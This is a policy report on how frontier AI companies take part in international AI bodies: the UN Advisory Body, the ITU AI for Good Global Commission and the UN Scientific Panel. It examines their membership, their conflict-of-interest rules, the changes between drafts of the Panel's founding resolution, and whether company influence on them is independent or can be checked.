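# Roles proposed for frontier AI companies in new international AI bodies

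## What roles a company can have in an international AI body

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Since 2023 governments have created several international bodies to study AI or discuss how to govern it. Researchers and officials have proposed others, including an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. These bodies need to know what the newest models can do and how they fail. A few companies hold much of that knowledge, but they also stand to gain or lose from the bodies' conclusions. Governments have let people from companies take part on several terms, and some proposals go as far as voting membership.

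### What companies know that others do not

Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts the UN set up to assess AI ("the Panel"). Those firms therefore make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. They also largely design the methods for testing their own models' safety. The law requires companies to disclose some information, but government experts mainly get the test data that developers choose to share, and most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up.

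The gap lasted six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Anthropic opened an early version to its own staff on 24 February 2026. In the company's tests, the model found and exploited, without human help, flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers did not know about. Anthropic published these findings on 7 April in its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. It also announced that it would not put the model on general sale and would give access only to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. Some outsiders, including government organisations, tested the model, but Anthropic chose them. The Panel first met on 3 March. A member who relied on Anthropic's published test results would have had none for this model until April.

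National governments can learn of a company's findings before international bodies do. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had already told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They do not mention telling any international body. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

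### Why a company needs a way in

States create intergovernmental bodies by agreement and are normally the members who vote, so a company cannot simply join. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, followed AI negotiations at the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the UN up to mid-2025. Natorski found that in most of them, governments consult companies, academics and campaigners early on but keep the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiation and how agreements are carried out.

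At the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, an expert group with some industry members drafted input for the 2019 recommendation on AI. Committees of governments then reworked that input and adopted the recommendation. The Council of Europe included the private sector in the preparatory work on its AI treaty, but states excluded the observers from the most sensitive stage of the talks at the request of the United States. The G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, has a Friends Group for states and a separate Partners' Community that includes Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as international organisations and civil society groups.

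Natorski's evidence concerns formal authority, but participants can have more influence than their formal authority gives them. Whoever writes the first draft has some influence over the final one, even without a vote. So it matters a good deal how a company is allowed to take part.

### The five roles

A company can take part in an international AI body in five main ways: a seat on an advisory council, a place on an expert roster, observer status, secondment and a voting constituency. The table defines each one and compares them on four questions.

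| Role | Who picks the person | For whom the person speaks | What the person can see | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advisory council:** a standing group that gives advice to a body and has no power to decide for it | The head of the body, or its member states | Usually themselves; in some designs, the employer | Papers written for the council and drafts of its advice | The advice, which the body is free to ignore |
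| **Expert roster:** named specialists whom a body appoints or calls on for particular work | The body, often from open applications | Themselves | The evidence and drafts for that work | The wording of the findings |
| **Observer:** a participant that may attend, and usually speak, but not vote | The company, once the body has admitted it | The company | Open meetings and the documents that go with them | Nothing directly; an observer can only persuade |
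| **Secondment:** a loan of staff, in which an employee works for another body for a time and then returns | The company and the host body together | The host body, while the loan lasts | Internal files, within the host's access rules | Whatever the host's own staff prepare |
| **Voting constituency:** a category of members, such as companies, that holds its own seats and votes | The companies | The company, or companies as a group | What other members see | Decisions, in proportion to its votes |

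Real bodies don't fit these categories exactly. For example, the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) did the work of an advisory council but lasted only about a year. The Panel is closest to an expert roster, since its members write the assessment themselves.

In both of those groups, members serve in their personal capacity and do not represent an employer or a state. Secretary-General António Guterres made this a condition when he launched the Advisory Body, whose members, the United Nations noted, had backgrounds in business, government and academia. An employer may not give a member instructions, but the member keeps any salary, shareholding or duty of confidentiality. A company scientist serving in a personal capacity can therefore offer judgement and experience but usually cannot share the company's unpublished results. An observer who speaks for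 the company can share only the results it has cleared. None of the five roles entirely removes this limit on what the body can learn.

A voting group's influence depends on the decision rule as much as on its number of seats. If companies hold three of thirty seats, their votes can change a simple-majority decision only when the other members are closely split, but if decisions must be unanimous, any one of the three can block them.

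### Four things to check about independence

Governments disagreed over how much influence states should have on the Panel but widely agreed that it needed protection from large technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of academies of science, medicine and engineering, warns in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent its writers are. Outsiders can check a body's claim to be independent when it is broken down into how members are selected, where the money comes from, who controls the text, and whether members disclose their interests and recuse themselves.

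Selection covers who may nominate members, who appoints them, and how many may come from one employer. The UN Secretary-General proposed the Panel's members, and the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, appointed them. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), allows no more than two members with the same affiliation. This prevents a single company from dominating the Panel but doesn't limit the industry as a whole, since twenty companies with two employees each would satisfy the cap.

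A company can support the Panel financially by donating to it or by paying the salary of an employee who serves on it. The resolution encourages private firms, among others, to make voluntary contributions, provided that these are made public. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the Panel's first report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. They do not treat this as evidence of capture. Dignum's experience on the Advisory Body gives the criticism some weight. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* describes a seat on the Panel as unpaid, so a member with a company job continues to rely on the company's salary.

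Whoever can change or block a sentence before publication controls the text. The Panel's findings need no UN review or approval, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A company's control depends on whether it sees drafts early and whether anyone has to act on its comments. Even a body that excludes companies from drafting can depend on them, because they supply so much of the evidence. Tucker and colleagues object that the Panel, in its first report, criticises developers for testing their own models but relies on developers' benchmark scores for its claims about what AI can do. They want the Panel to explain how it corrects for that.

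A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal interest that could bias someone's judgement on the body's work. Disclosure means telling the body, and preferably the public, about the conflict, and recusal means stepping out of a discussion or decision because of it. The Panel's founding resolution requires candidates to declare their interests at nomination and to keep the declaration current if they win a seat, but it has no rule on when a member must recuse themselves. Tucker and colleagues recommend a standing conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules. Such rules are hard to write for frontier AI because a company scientist has a stake in nearly every page about advanced models. A rule strict enough to remove the whole conflict would also remove the expertise the body chose the scientist for. A narrower rule might let the scientist answer questions about their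 employer's models but bar them from drafting or approving passages about those models.

### One scientist, five routes

Suppose Marta tests models for hacking ability at a frontier AI company. An international body is preparing its yearly assessment, and one chapter covers whether AI can find serious flaws in widely used software. Marta has watched an unreleased model do this, but her contract forbids her to tell anyone outside the company about it without permission.

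If the head of the body appoints a company employee to its **advisory council**, she serves in her personal capacity and meets the other advisers a few times a year. She sees an outline of the chapter and can urge its authors to allow for models much stronger than those on the market, though she cannot say why she is so sure. The authors don't have to follow her advice. The main safeguard is disclosure, since her colleagues can discount her views only if they know who pays her.

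On the **expert roster**, she writes part of the chapter. She reads all the evidence for it and every draft, and her wording reaches governments. She still cannot cite the result she has seen, but she helps choose whether the chapter calls such attacks "possible" or "likely", which could affect how strictly governments regulate her employer. Recusal matters more in this role than on the council because she is shaping a finding.

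As an **observer**, the employee attends on her company's behalf and speaks for it. If the company wants the result known, its lawyers clear a slide and she presents it, so the body may learn the fact she had to withhold as an adviser and as an author. But it learns nothing the company would rather keep quiet. She is also excluded when the members negotiate the text in closed session.

In a **secondment**, a company employee works in the body's offices for a year, under the orders of its director. She helps design the tests and may handle confidential submissions from her employer's competitors. No other role gives the body daily use of her skills. When she returns to the company, she will know how the body tests models and perhaps how rival models scored, so the terms of her return need as much care as the terms of her arrival. Someone should also check which of the two employers paid her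 during the year.

In a **voting constituency**, the company's representative holds one of the companies' seats and votes on whether to publish the chapter. She openly follows her company's instructions. A recusal rule could keep her out of votes on her own company's models, but the other companies' representatives would still vote on a chapter that affects the whole industry.

### From the Advisory Body to the first Dialogue

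At the UN, the present arrangements took shape in less than three years.

- **26 October 2023.** Guterres announced the Advisory Body. In its final report, in 2024, it proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.
- **22 September 2024.** The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, and with it decided to create both.
- **26 August 2025.** The Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus. It set the terms of the Panel and of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others.
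- **12 February 2026.** The Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Ukraine abstained and raised a possible conflict of interest over the expert whom Russia had nominated. Britain urged the new members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.
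- **6–7 July 2026.** The first Dialogue met in Geneva, with the Panel's preliminary report before it. Delegations came from 163 countries, along with more than 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society and elsewhere, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The second is due in New York in May 2027.

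## Executives on UN advisory bodies

Company executives have sat as full members on two UN advisory councils on AI. The first was the Advisory Body, which published its final report in September 2024. The second is the AI for Good Global Commission (the Global Commission), a looser group that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technologies, launched in July 2026. Executives had about one seat in eight on the Advisory Body and about three in five on the Global Commission when it began. Both councils only give advice, so any influence the executives had would appear in that advice.

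### Who sat on the Advisory Body

Guterres chose 39 members from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Member states could nominate candidates, and people could put themselves forward through a public call. One co-chair was James Manyika, a senior vice president of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. The other, Carme Artigas, had been Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI.

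Five of the 39 members, or 13%, held posts at technology companies, going by the job titles in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*:

- James Manyika of Google
- Natasha Crampton, chief responsible AI officer at Microsoft
- Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI
- Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony
- Nazneen Rajani, founder and chief executive of Collinear AI

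Counting Ian Bremmer, who founded the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, would bring the total to six, or 15%. Most of the others were academics, government officials or people from foundations and campaign groups. Anthropic and Meta had nobody on the list, and both members from Chinese institutions were academics. More than six members may have had a financial tie to the industry, because job titles don't show shareholdings, consulting work or research grants.

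Business also had a stronger position than its share of seats suggests, because one of the two co-chairs came from Google, and a co-chair usually has more say over a group's agenda and drafts than an ordinary member. The terms of reference gave every stakeholder group a place on the Advisory Body's Executive Committee, so business had at least one seat there. The terms don't define what the co-chairs or the committee could decide.

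### What "personal capacity" and "majority consensus" meant

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, opens by stating that members served in their personal capacity and that its wording implies no endorsement by their organisations. Google is therefore not committed to the report, although one of its senior vice presidents co-chaired the body, and it had no formal right to change the text. But nothing in the terms of reference stopped members from asking colleagues at work about a proposal or from sharing their employer's view of it.

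The members also called the report a "majority consensus", and no member had to endorse every point. They affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with it ("unilateral" presumably means "unanimous" here). The five members from companies could not have blocked a passage that the other 34 wanted.

The report's opening statement doesn't record who disagreed with what, so a reader can't tell a sentence that was softened to win support from one that every member wanted from the start. Suppose 30 members had wanted the report to say that companies must disclose serious accidents, and the five company members and four others had objected. The sentence could have stayed in, and all 39 names would still have appeared at the back. Or the co-chairs might have changed "must" to "should" to keep the nine objectors' support.

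The Advisory Body's one-page terms of reference had no clause on conflicts of interest, required no disclosure from members and gave no grounds for recusal. They required the body to respect national, regional and "industry prerogatives" in the governance of AI, which put companies in the same list as states, but they did not define the phrase. Under the terms, the body's money came from donors outside the UN's regular budget. The terms did not name the donors or bar AI companies from being among them.

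### What the Advisory Body recommended for industry

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations, including a global fund for AI and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. Companies have the clearest role in three others, and the terms of their participation differ considerably across the three.

The members wanted an independent scientific panel partly because companies with expensive laboratories know so much more about AI than everyone else. Its 30 to 50 unpaid experts would serve in their personal capacity and mostly summarise existing research. The members proposed neither reserving seats for companies nor banning their employees. They hoped the UN could offer a "safe harbour" where researchers would exchange ideas, including researchers from companies that might otherwise stay away. They also worried that financial interests were steering basic research as it moved into private firms,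 and they wanted the panel to encourage more basic research in public institutions.

The recommendation would not require companies to share any test results. This is a serious gap because the body's stated purpose includes reducing the companies' information advantage.

Governments would meet twice a year for the policy dialogue. They would lead one part of each session, on national approaches, and take expert input from technology companies and civil society in the other. Participants could also voluntarily report serious AI incidents. The members suggested separate workshops too, with companies among those invited. Possible subjects included limits on open-source release of the most advanced AI, the threshold for reporting incidents, and the use of competition law against concentrations of power among technology companies.

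Company representatives would sit on the standards exchange alongside standards organisations, civil society and members of the scientific panel. They would keep a register of definitions and of standards for measuring AI systems, debate how good those standards are, and identify where new ones are needed. The advisory body's members had counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards bodies by mid-2024, up from 58 in 2022, but there were no agreed definitions of words such as "fairness" or "safety".

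Of the three, the standards exchange would give companies the most direct influence. People would attend as representatives of their companies, and an agreed way of measuring safety could affect which products pass a test. Yet the recommendation doesn't limit the share of seats companies can hold or set a rule for settling disagreements.

### Looking for the company members' influence

Companies would probably have welcomed three of the choices in these proposals, and a sceptic could see a pattern in that. Incident reporting is voluntary, and the scientific panel has no right to company data. The terms of reference allowed for detailed recommendations on a new international AI agency, but the members proposed a light office and left a stronger institution for later, in case the risks grew.

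But governments had their own reasons to prefer them. Many states dislike giving an international agency new powers, and a proposal that states would reject is of little use to a Secretary-General. The instruction to respect industry's prerogatives was also in the terms of reference, which describe the members as not yet chosen. If that instruction made the report milder, whoever wrote the terms was responsible, not the five company members.

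Other passages suggest that the company members did not control the text. The report states that nothing can justify the concentration of decision-making in the AI technology sector. Its conclusion calls governance by a few developers, or by the countries that host them, deeply unfair to everyone else.

The discussion of open and closed AI systems is probably the best test of company influence on the report, because Google and OpenAI had money at stake in it. A chart in the report puts Google's PaLM model at the fully closed end of the scale and shows OpenAI's GPT-3 as available only through a controlled service. The members noted that companies often cite safety as their reason for withholding details, and that corporate interests often influence the definition of "open source". They recommended a middle course that would let outsiders audit the data used to train a model. Neither company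 would have chosen that wording. The company members may have softened a harsher draft, but readers can't tell from the final text.

Company ideas could also have reached the report through consultations, without the help of any company member. The consultations listed for 2024 include a visit to Silicon Valley in April and sessions at the World Economic Forum in Davos and the Mobile World Congress, a phone industry trade show.

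None of the three recommendations is attributed to an individual member, so a researcher could not trace any passage to an executive without drafts showing members' comments, minutes of the meetings, or accounts from people who attended. Comparing the interim report of December 2023 with the final report would show what changed, but not who asked for each change.

### Who sits on the Global Commission

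The Global Commission had 44 founding members when it was announced on 2 July 2026. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, are its co-chairs. The ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is vice-chair. The full list appears in Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission to expand access* (2026), and by job title it divides as follows:

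| Where the founding members work | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, including investment firms | 27 | 61% |
| National governments | 8 | 18% |
| International organisations | 6 | 14% |
| Other bodies | 3 | 7% |

The "other" group includes the head of GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, so one could fairly count 28 people from business.

Several members come from companies that train AI models or make the chips for them. They include Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI developer Cohere. Manyika has served on both councils. The AI for Good Global Commission's *Commissioner — James Manyika* lists his earlier role as co-chair of the Advisory Body. Google was therefore a founding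 participant.

No one from OpenAI or Meta was a founding member of the AI for Good Global Commission. The commission has announced on its *About the Commission* page that more commissioners will join, but the page does not name them or their companies.

Although companies have a majority, frontier AI companies do not. Many of the 27 firms, such as the drug maker Pfizer, the steelmaker ArcelorMittal, the delivery company FedEx and the phone company Vodafone, mainly buy AI or supply the networks it runs on. Their interests can differ from those of AI developers. A steelmaker probably wants cheap and reliable AI, while the developer selling it may want high prices and light regulation.

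The expertise is also narrower than you would expect from the number of seats. Chief executives and presidents know their companies' strategies and can commit money, but they seldom run the tests that reveal how a model fails. Nobody on the founding list has a university post as their main listed job, whereas the Advisory Body had more than a dozen academics. The government members come from Estonia, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, Singapore and Togo. The United States and China, where most frontier AI companies are based, have companies on the Global Commission but no government members.

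### A broad mandate with few rules

The AI for Good Global Commission has a broad mandate. The work planned in its *Strategic Overview* includes the limits of large language models, access to computing and to data in many languages, workers' readiness, and the balance between rapid innovation and accountability. It also includes the concentration of computing power and data, and AI's effect on young people's judgement and learning. Commissioners meet once a year, at the ITU's AI for Good Global Summit, and issue "calls to action", which are short statements of priorities tied to specific initiatives. The Office of the President of Iceland's *No one country or actor can govern artificial intelligence* (2026) lists policy recommendations as part of the Commission's task.

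The Global Commission has three focus areas, which it calls trust, access and impact, and all three affect its members' businesses. Work on access means building infrastructure and skills, and Nvidia, Qualcomm and several phone companies sell that infrastructure. Work on impact means agreeing on public-private commitments to use AI on global problems, which could bring contracts for developers. Under trust, commissioners are to examine how much intervention responsible AI development needs and who should intervene, which bears on how frontier AI companies themselves are regulated.

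With so many interests in the room, one would expect rules for handling them. Here is how the two councils compare on paper:

| | Advisory Body | Global Commission |
|---|---|---|
| **How members were chosen** | By the Secretary-General, from state nominations and a public call | No procedure given |
| **Whom members speak for** | Themselves | Not specified |
| **How the group agrees on a text** | "Majority consensus" | No rule given |
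| **Money and staff** | Donor funds; a small UN secretariat | ITU secretariat; no rule on outside money |
| **Conflicts of interest** | No rule in the terms of reference | No rule in the mandate or on the *About* page |

The ITU may have internal rules that cover some of this, but outsiders can't check whether a body follows rules they haven't seen. The most awkward of these gaps is the lack of information about whom members speak for. A statement from the Global Commission carries some commitment from Anthropic if Clark speaks for the company, but not if he speaks for himself, in which case a promise of "public-private commitments" means much less. The co-chairs' term is also vague. Telecompaper's *ITU formally launches 'AI for Good Global Commission'* reports that Kagame and Benioff will serve an "initial term" but doesn't give its length.

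### The Broadband Commission as a model

The organisers' main argument is that governments can't spread the benefits of AI without the companies that build it. Kagame argued this at the launch and added that companies couldn't do it alone either, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Benioff argued that only a dialogue among many kinds of participants could produce enough shared understanding to move forward.

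Both pointed to the Broadband Commission for Sustainable Development, which the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010 to promote internet access. Kagame, who also co-chaired this commission, thought it had delivered results because connectivity rose on every continent during its lifetime. That is weak evidence, since phone companies were expanding their networks anyway and connectivity might have risen about as fast without the commission.

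In *Another Commission for Global AI Governance*, Munga (2026) describes a more mixed record. Munga, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, credits the Broadband Commission with making more than 70 policy recommendations in 15 annual reports and helping to start Giga, a project to connect schools to the internet. But when the commission ended in 2025, it had missed several of its more ambitious targets, including getting everyone online; only 36% of people in Africa use the internet.

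Munga also worries about duplication, because the Panel, the Dialogue, the Global Commission and an older UN forum on digital cooperation all met in Geneva in the same month with similar agendas. Munga nevertheless sees the company members as an asset because they could help finance AI infrastructure in poorer regions. African governments have proposed a $60 billion fund for this, which has yet to take off. Munga would have the Global Commission work out practical responses to the risks and opportunities in the Panel's annual report, so that executives would discuss what to do after scientists had assessed the evidence.

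Critics have also objected to the membership. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, described the Global Commission as full of Big Tech executives and predicted scepticism or a backlash, citing polls that show little public confidence in large technology companies. The article quotes no named critic of the Global Commission. It also cites no decision that executives have distorted, since it appeared before the first meeting. It is weak evidence about executives' influence, but it illustrates how seating so many of them without published safeguards can damage public trust.

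According to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission*, the commission will struggle to agree on anything concrete because governments disagree widely about regulation, and individual companies may not carry out what it does agree on. Axios expected it to have the most success in bringing AI to the 2.2 billion people who are still offline.

That expectation fits the history. In broadband, a phone company's wish to sell more connections roughly matched the public goal of connecting more people. Company and public interests overlap in a similar way in much of the Global Commission's work on access, but not in its work on trust, where the public may need a rule that costs the companies money. The Broadband Commission's history offers little reassurance about the work on trust, because expanding a service is a different task from deciding how strictly to regulate it.

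### What the first meeting produced

The commissioners first met in Geneva on 8 July 2026, in a meeting chaired by Paul Kagame, Marc Benioff and Doreen Bogdan-Martin. Kagame had said the aim was to turn whatever they agreed into practical outcomes, not just to have a conversation.

Commissioners called for urgent action on trust, fair access and real-world uses of AI, according to the ITU's 10 July press release, *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The release mentions no adopted text, funding pledge, deadline or company commitment. Three weeks after the meeting, Munga still considered it an open question how the Global Commission would complement the UN's other AI bodies in practice.

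The call for action also closely matches an agenda that predates the commissioners' meeting. A June version of the AI for Good Global Commission's web page already listed trust, access and impact as its focus areas. Benioff had told Axios before the meeting that it would cover infrastructure, the use of AI in fields such as health and education, and trust and safety. So there is no sign that the discussion on 8 July changed the priorities. Benioff or other founding members may have helped set them earlier, while the ITU was preparing the launch, but neither the mandate nor the web page identifies who proposed them.

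In June, the web page described the participants as coming from government, business, civil society and international institutions. By August, that sentence no longer included civil society. The founding list includes only a few people from outside government and business, such as Father Eric Salobir of the Human Technology Foundation, so the edit may only have brought the description closer to the actual membership. There is no evidence that a company asked for the change.

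In the same week, the ITU's AI for Good programme announced a new group to develop frameworks for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The group will work on digital identities for agents and on ways to keep their behaviour trustworthy and accountable. The ITU announced it as a project of AI for Good and did not connect it to the AI for Good Global Commission or to Benioff. Salesforce has an obvious interest in the group's frameworks because it sells such agents, under the name Agentforce. *Co-Chair — Marc Benioff*, his official biography from the Global Commission, credits the company with leading a "revolution" in the field. But showing that Salesforce influenced the decision would require knowing who proposed the group and when, and whether the company's staff helped to draft its remit.

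## Company employees on the UN scientific panel

The Panel's members write the assessment that governments receive, so a company employee among them can shape its findings directly, whereas members of the Advisory Body and the Global Commission could only give advice. Four of the 40 members work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and several others hold posts at smaller firms or at companies outside the United States. The governments that created the Panel let company employees join, but required members to disclose their interests to protect it from company influence.

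### What resolution 79/325 allows

Members serve for three years in their personal capacity under UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, which created the Panel. No more than two members may share the same nationality or affiliation. The resolution bars employees of the UN system from membership but does not bar company employees.

Members must disclose their conflicts of interest at nomination and throughout their term, but the resolution doesn't specify who reads the disclosures, whether the public may see them, or what happens if one reveals a serious conflict. It does require donations to the Panel, including those from companies, to be public.

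The duty to disclose applies only to candidates and members, not to the outside experts whom the Panel may consult informally. A safety researcher at OpenAI could comment on a draft chapter without declaring anything, unless the Panel made its own rule. Informal consultation may be the easiest way for the Panel to learn from companies that have no employee among its members, but it also has the fewest safeguards.

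### How the rules changed between drafts

Governments had a first draft, the "zero draft", by 19 March 2025. In the white paper *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), researchers at Oxford revised their recommendations for the Panel to reflect this draft. Revisions 2, 3 and 4 of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* show how the rules affecting companies changed after that.

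| Rule | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosing conflicts of interest** | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| **Conflicts covered** | All "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts | All conflicts | All conflicts | All conflicts |
| **Limit of two members** | None | Per nationality | Per affiliation | Per nationality and per affiliation |
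| **UN employees** | No rule | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| **Donations** | No duty to publish | Public | Public | Public |
| **Informal advice from outside experts** | Not mentioned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The most important change is from "encourages" to "requires". Under revision 2, a candidate who owned shares in an AI company could have chosen not to disclose them without breaking a rule. Revision 3 requires the candidate to disclose them.

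But revision 3 also dropped the words "actual, potential and perceived", which may have narrowed what members have to disclose. Suppose a member's sister runs a team at Google and the two never discuss work. The member might honestly believe that the tie doesn't affect their judgement, but revision 2 would have covered it as a perceived conflict. The examples in the adopted text are interests that "may affect impartiality or independence". This probably still covers potential conflicts, but a member could argue that it excludes merely perceived ones. The drafts don't explain the change. Somebody may have asked for a narrower duty, or the drafters may have thought that "all conflicts" already covered everything.

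The limit on affiliations first appeared in revision 4, where it replaced the limit on nationalities. Under that draft, the Secretary-General could have proposed ten Americans from ten institutions. The adopted text has both limits. Without the one on affiliations, he could have proposed ten Google researchers from ten countries. No version defines "affiliation", so it is unclear whether Google and Google DeepMind count as one affiliation or two, or how to count a person who works for both a company and a university.

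None of these versions barred company employees or limited the industry's total share of the seats.

### What the negotiators wanted

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, later described the talks for the Council on Foreign Relations. He said the bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any way for governments to influence the Panel.

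Both sides agreed much more easily about big technology companies. Industry pays for a large share of AI research, and Oweke argues that this favours commercial uses over the study of AI's effects on society. Governments wanted the Panel to help correct that. They also wanted to protect it from the UN, whose agencies compete for AI work and donors' money. That is probably why UN employees can't be members.

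Oweke doubts that governments can keep company influence out of the panel when four of its 40 experts have their main jobs at big American technology firms. He notes that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees.

This is one negotiator's account, but the drafts partly support it, since the rules on disclosure and donations became stricter during the talks. The final rules are still much weaker for company employees, who only have to fill in a declaration, than for UN employees, who can't join at all. The difference is fairly reasonable, because the Panel can use the UN's staff without making them members, whereas a ban on company employees would have excluded many of the people who know the most about advanced AI.

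Governments also left the Panel's procedures open. According to Oweke, they couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The Panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs therefore have to work out its rules on conflicts of interest, evidence and decision-making.

### Members with company posts

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page describes each member in a sentence or two. Six members have senior posts at companies that develop or sell AI or related technology. The table lists each company's business separately from the member's role there, because an employee of a frontier AI company may not work on its most advanced models.

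| Member and nationality | Listed company post | Does the company train frontier models? | Does the listed job concern frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Girmaw Abebe Tadesse**, Ethiopia | Head of Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya | Partly: it trains its own models and has invested heavily in OpenAI | No: applied projects with governments, charities and universities |
| **Joëlle Barral**, France | Leader of AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind | Yes | Unclear: listed expertise is in imaging and robotics |
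| **Maximilian Nickel**, Germany | Research director at Meta | Yes | Yes: research on their alignment and democratic governance |
| **Silvio Savarese**, Italy | Chief scientist at Salesforce | No: it mainly sells business software and AI agents | Not directly: specialises in AI agents and trust |
| **Andrei Neznamov**, Russia | Managing director for "human-centric AI" at Sberbank | No: it develops GigaChat, a Russian language model | No: ethics and governance |
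| **Román Orús**, Spain | Co-founder and chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing | No | No: quantum computing and AI |

Nickel's job is the closest to frontier AI development. Nickel leads Meta's research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and should know a good deal about how large models go wrong. Nobody in the table has the listed job of training a company's most capable model or testing it for dangerous abilities.

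This weakens the case for the present arrangement. A health researcher at a frontier AI company depends on the same employer as the engineer who trains its main model, but can usually tell the Panel much less about how that model fails. Going by the job descriptions, the Panel has accepted the conflict of interest without gaining much of the expertise that would justify it. The descriptions are short, and a research leader at Google DeepMind may see plenty of unpublished results, but would still be bound by the duty of confidentiality.

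Two more members run or part-own smaller businesses. Tuka Alhanai, who leads a research group at New York University Abu Dhabi, is a founding partner of the AI services firm Ghamut, and Awa Bousso Dramé is chief executive of CoastGIS. Including them brings the total to eight members, or 20%. Counting only people at the four big American firms, the share is 10%, slightly below the 13% of Advisory Body members who worked for technology companies.

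Three other members' ties are harder to classify because they founded companies and may still own shares in them. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese group that makes the Qwen models, and now directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute. Vukosi Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, a start-up, and Piotr Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions. The members' page doesn't show whether the three kept shares, and only their declarations of interest would.

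No member is listed as working for OpenAI or Anthropic. It is unclear whether anyone from either company was among the roughly 2,600 applicants. The Panel has to learn about both companies' models from published documents, outside testers and informal conversations.

The membership also shows that the limits of two have little effect on companies. The four members who work at big American firms come from Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy, so they don't count toward the limit on Americans. The two Americans on the Panel are Vipin Kumar, a professor at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired professor from the University of Colorado. No company has more than one employee on the Panel, and only Princeton University and ETH Zurich reach the limit of two per institution.

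### The vote on the members

In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's 40 members. The resolution itself had passed by consensus. The United States, one of the two countries that voted against the appointments, had asked for the recorded vote, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The United States objected to the UN's role in governing AI, not to company influence. Lauren Lovelace, the US representative, said that AI governance was "not a matter for the UN to dictate" (Desmarais, *UN creates first global AI safety panel*). Lovelace wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

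The vote still matters for the Panel's access to information. Most frontier AI companies are American, and a US government that rejects the Panel is unlikely to share with it what those companies disclose in confidence, so the Panel will probably depend more on what companies and their employees volunteer.

Ukraine's complaint about a conflict of interest presumably concerned Neznamov, the only Russian member. The Russian state controls Sberbank, and Neznamov also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. In a case like this, independence from companies can't really be separated from independence from governments. The Assembly appointed Neznamov with the others, and the resolution gave it no procedure for examining a complaint about one candidate.

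### Undisclosed interests and unspecified donations

The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. A week later, Tucker and colleagues argued that the report failed to establish the Panel's independence from industry or governments. They complained that outsiders had no way to check, but they did not accuse any member of acting improperly.

The preliminary report contains no declarations of members' interests. It lists each member's name and country but not their employer, so someone reading the passages on open models would have to look elsewhere to learn that one member, Maximilian Nickel, works for Meta. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish a full declaration for each member, as some other scientific committees do.

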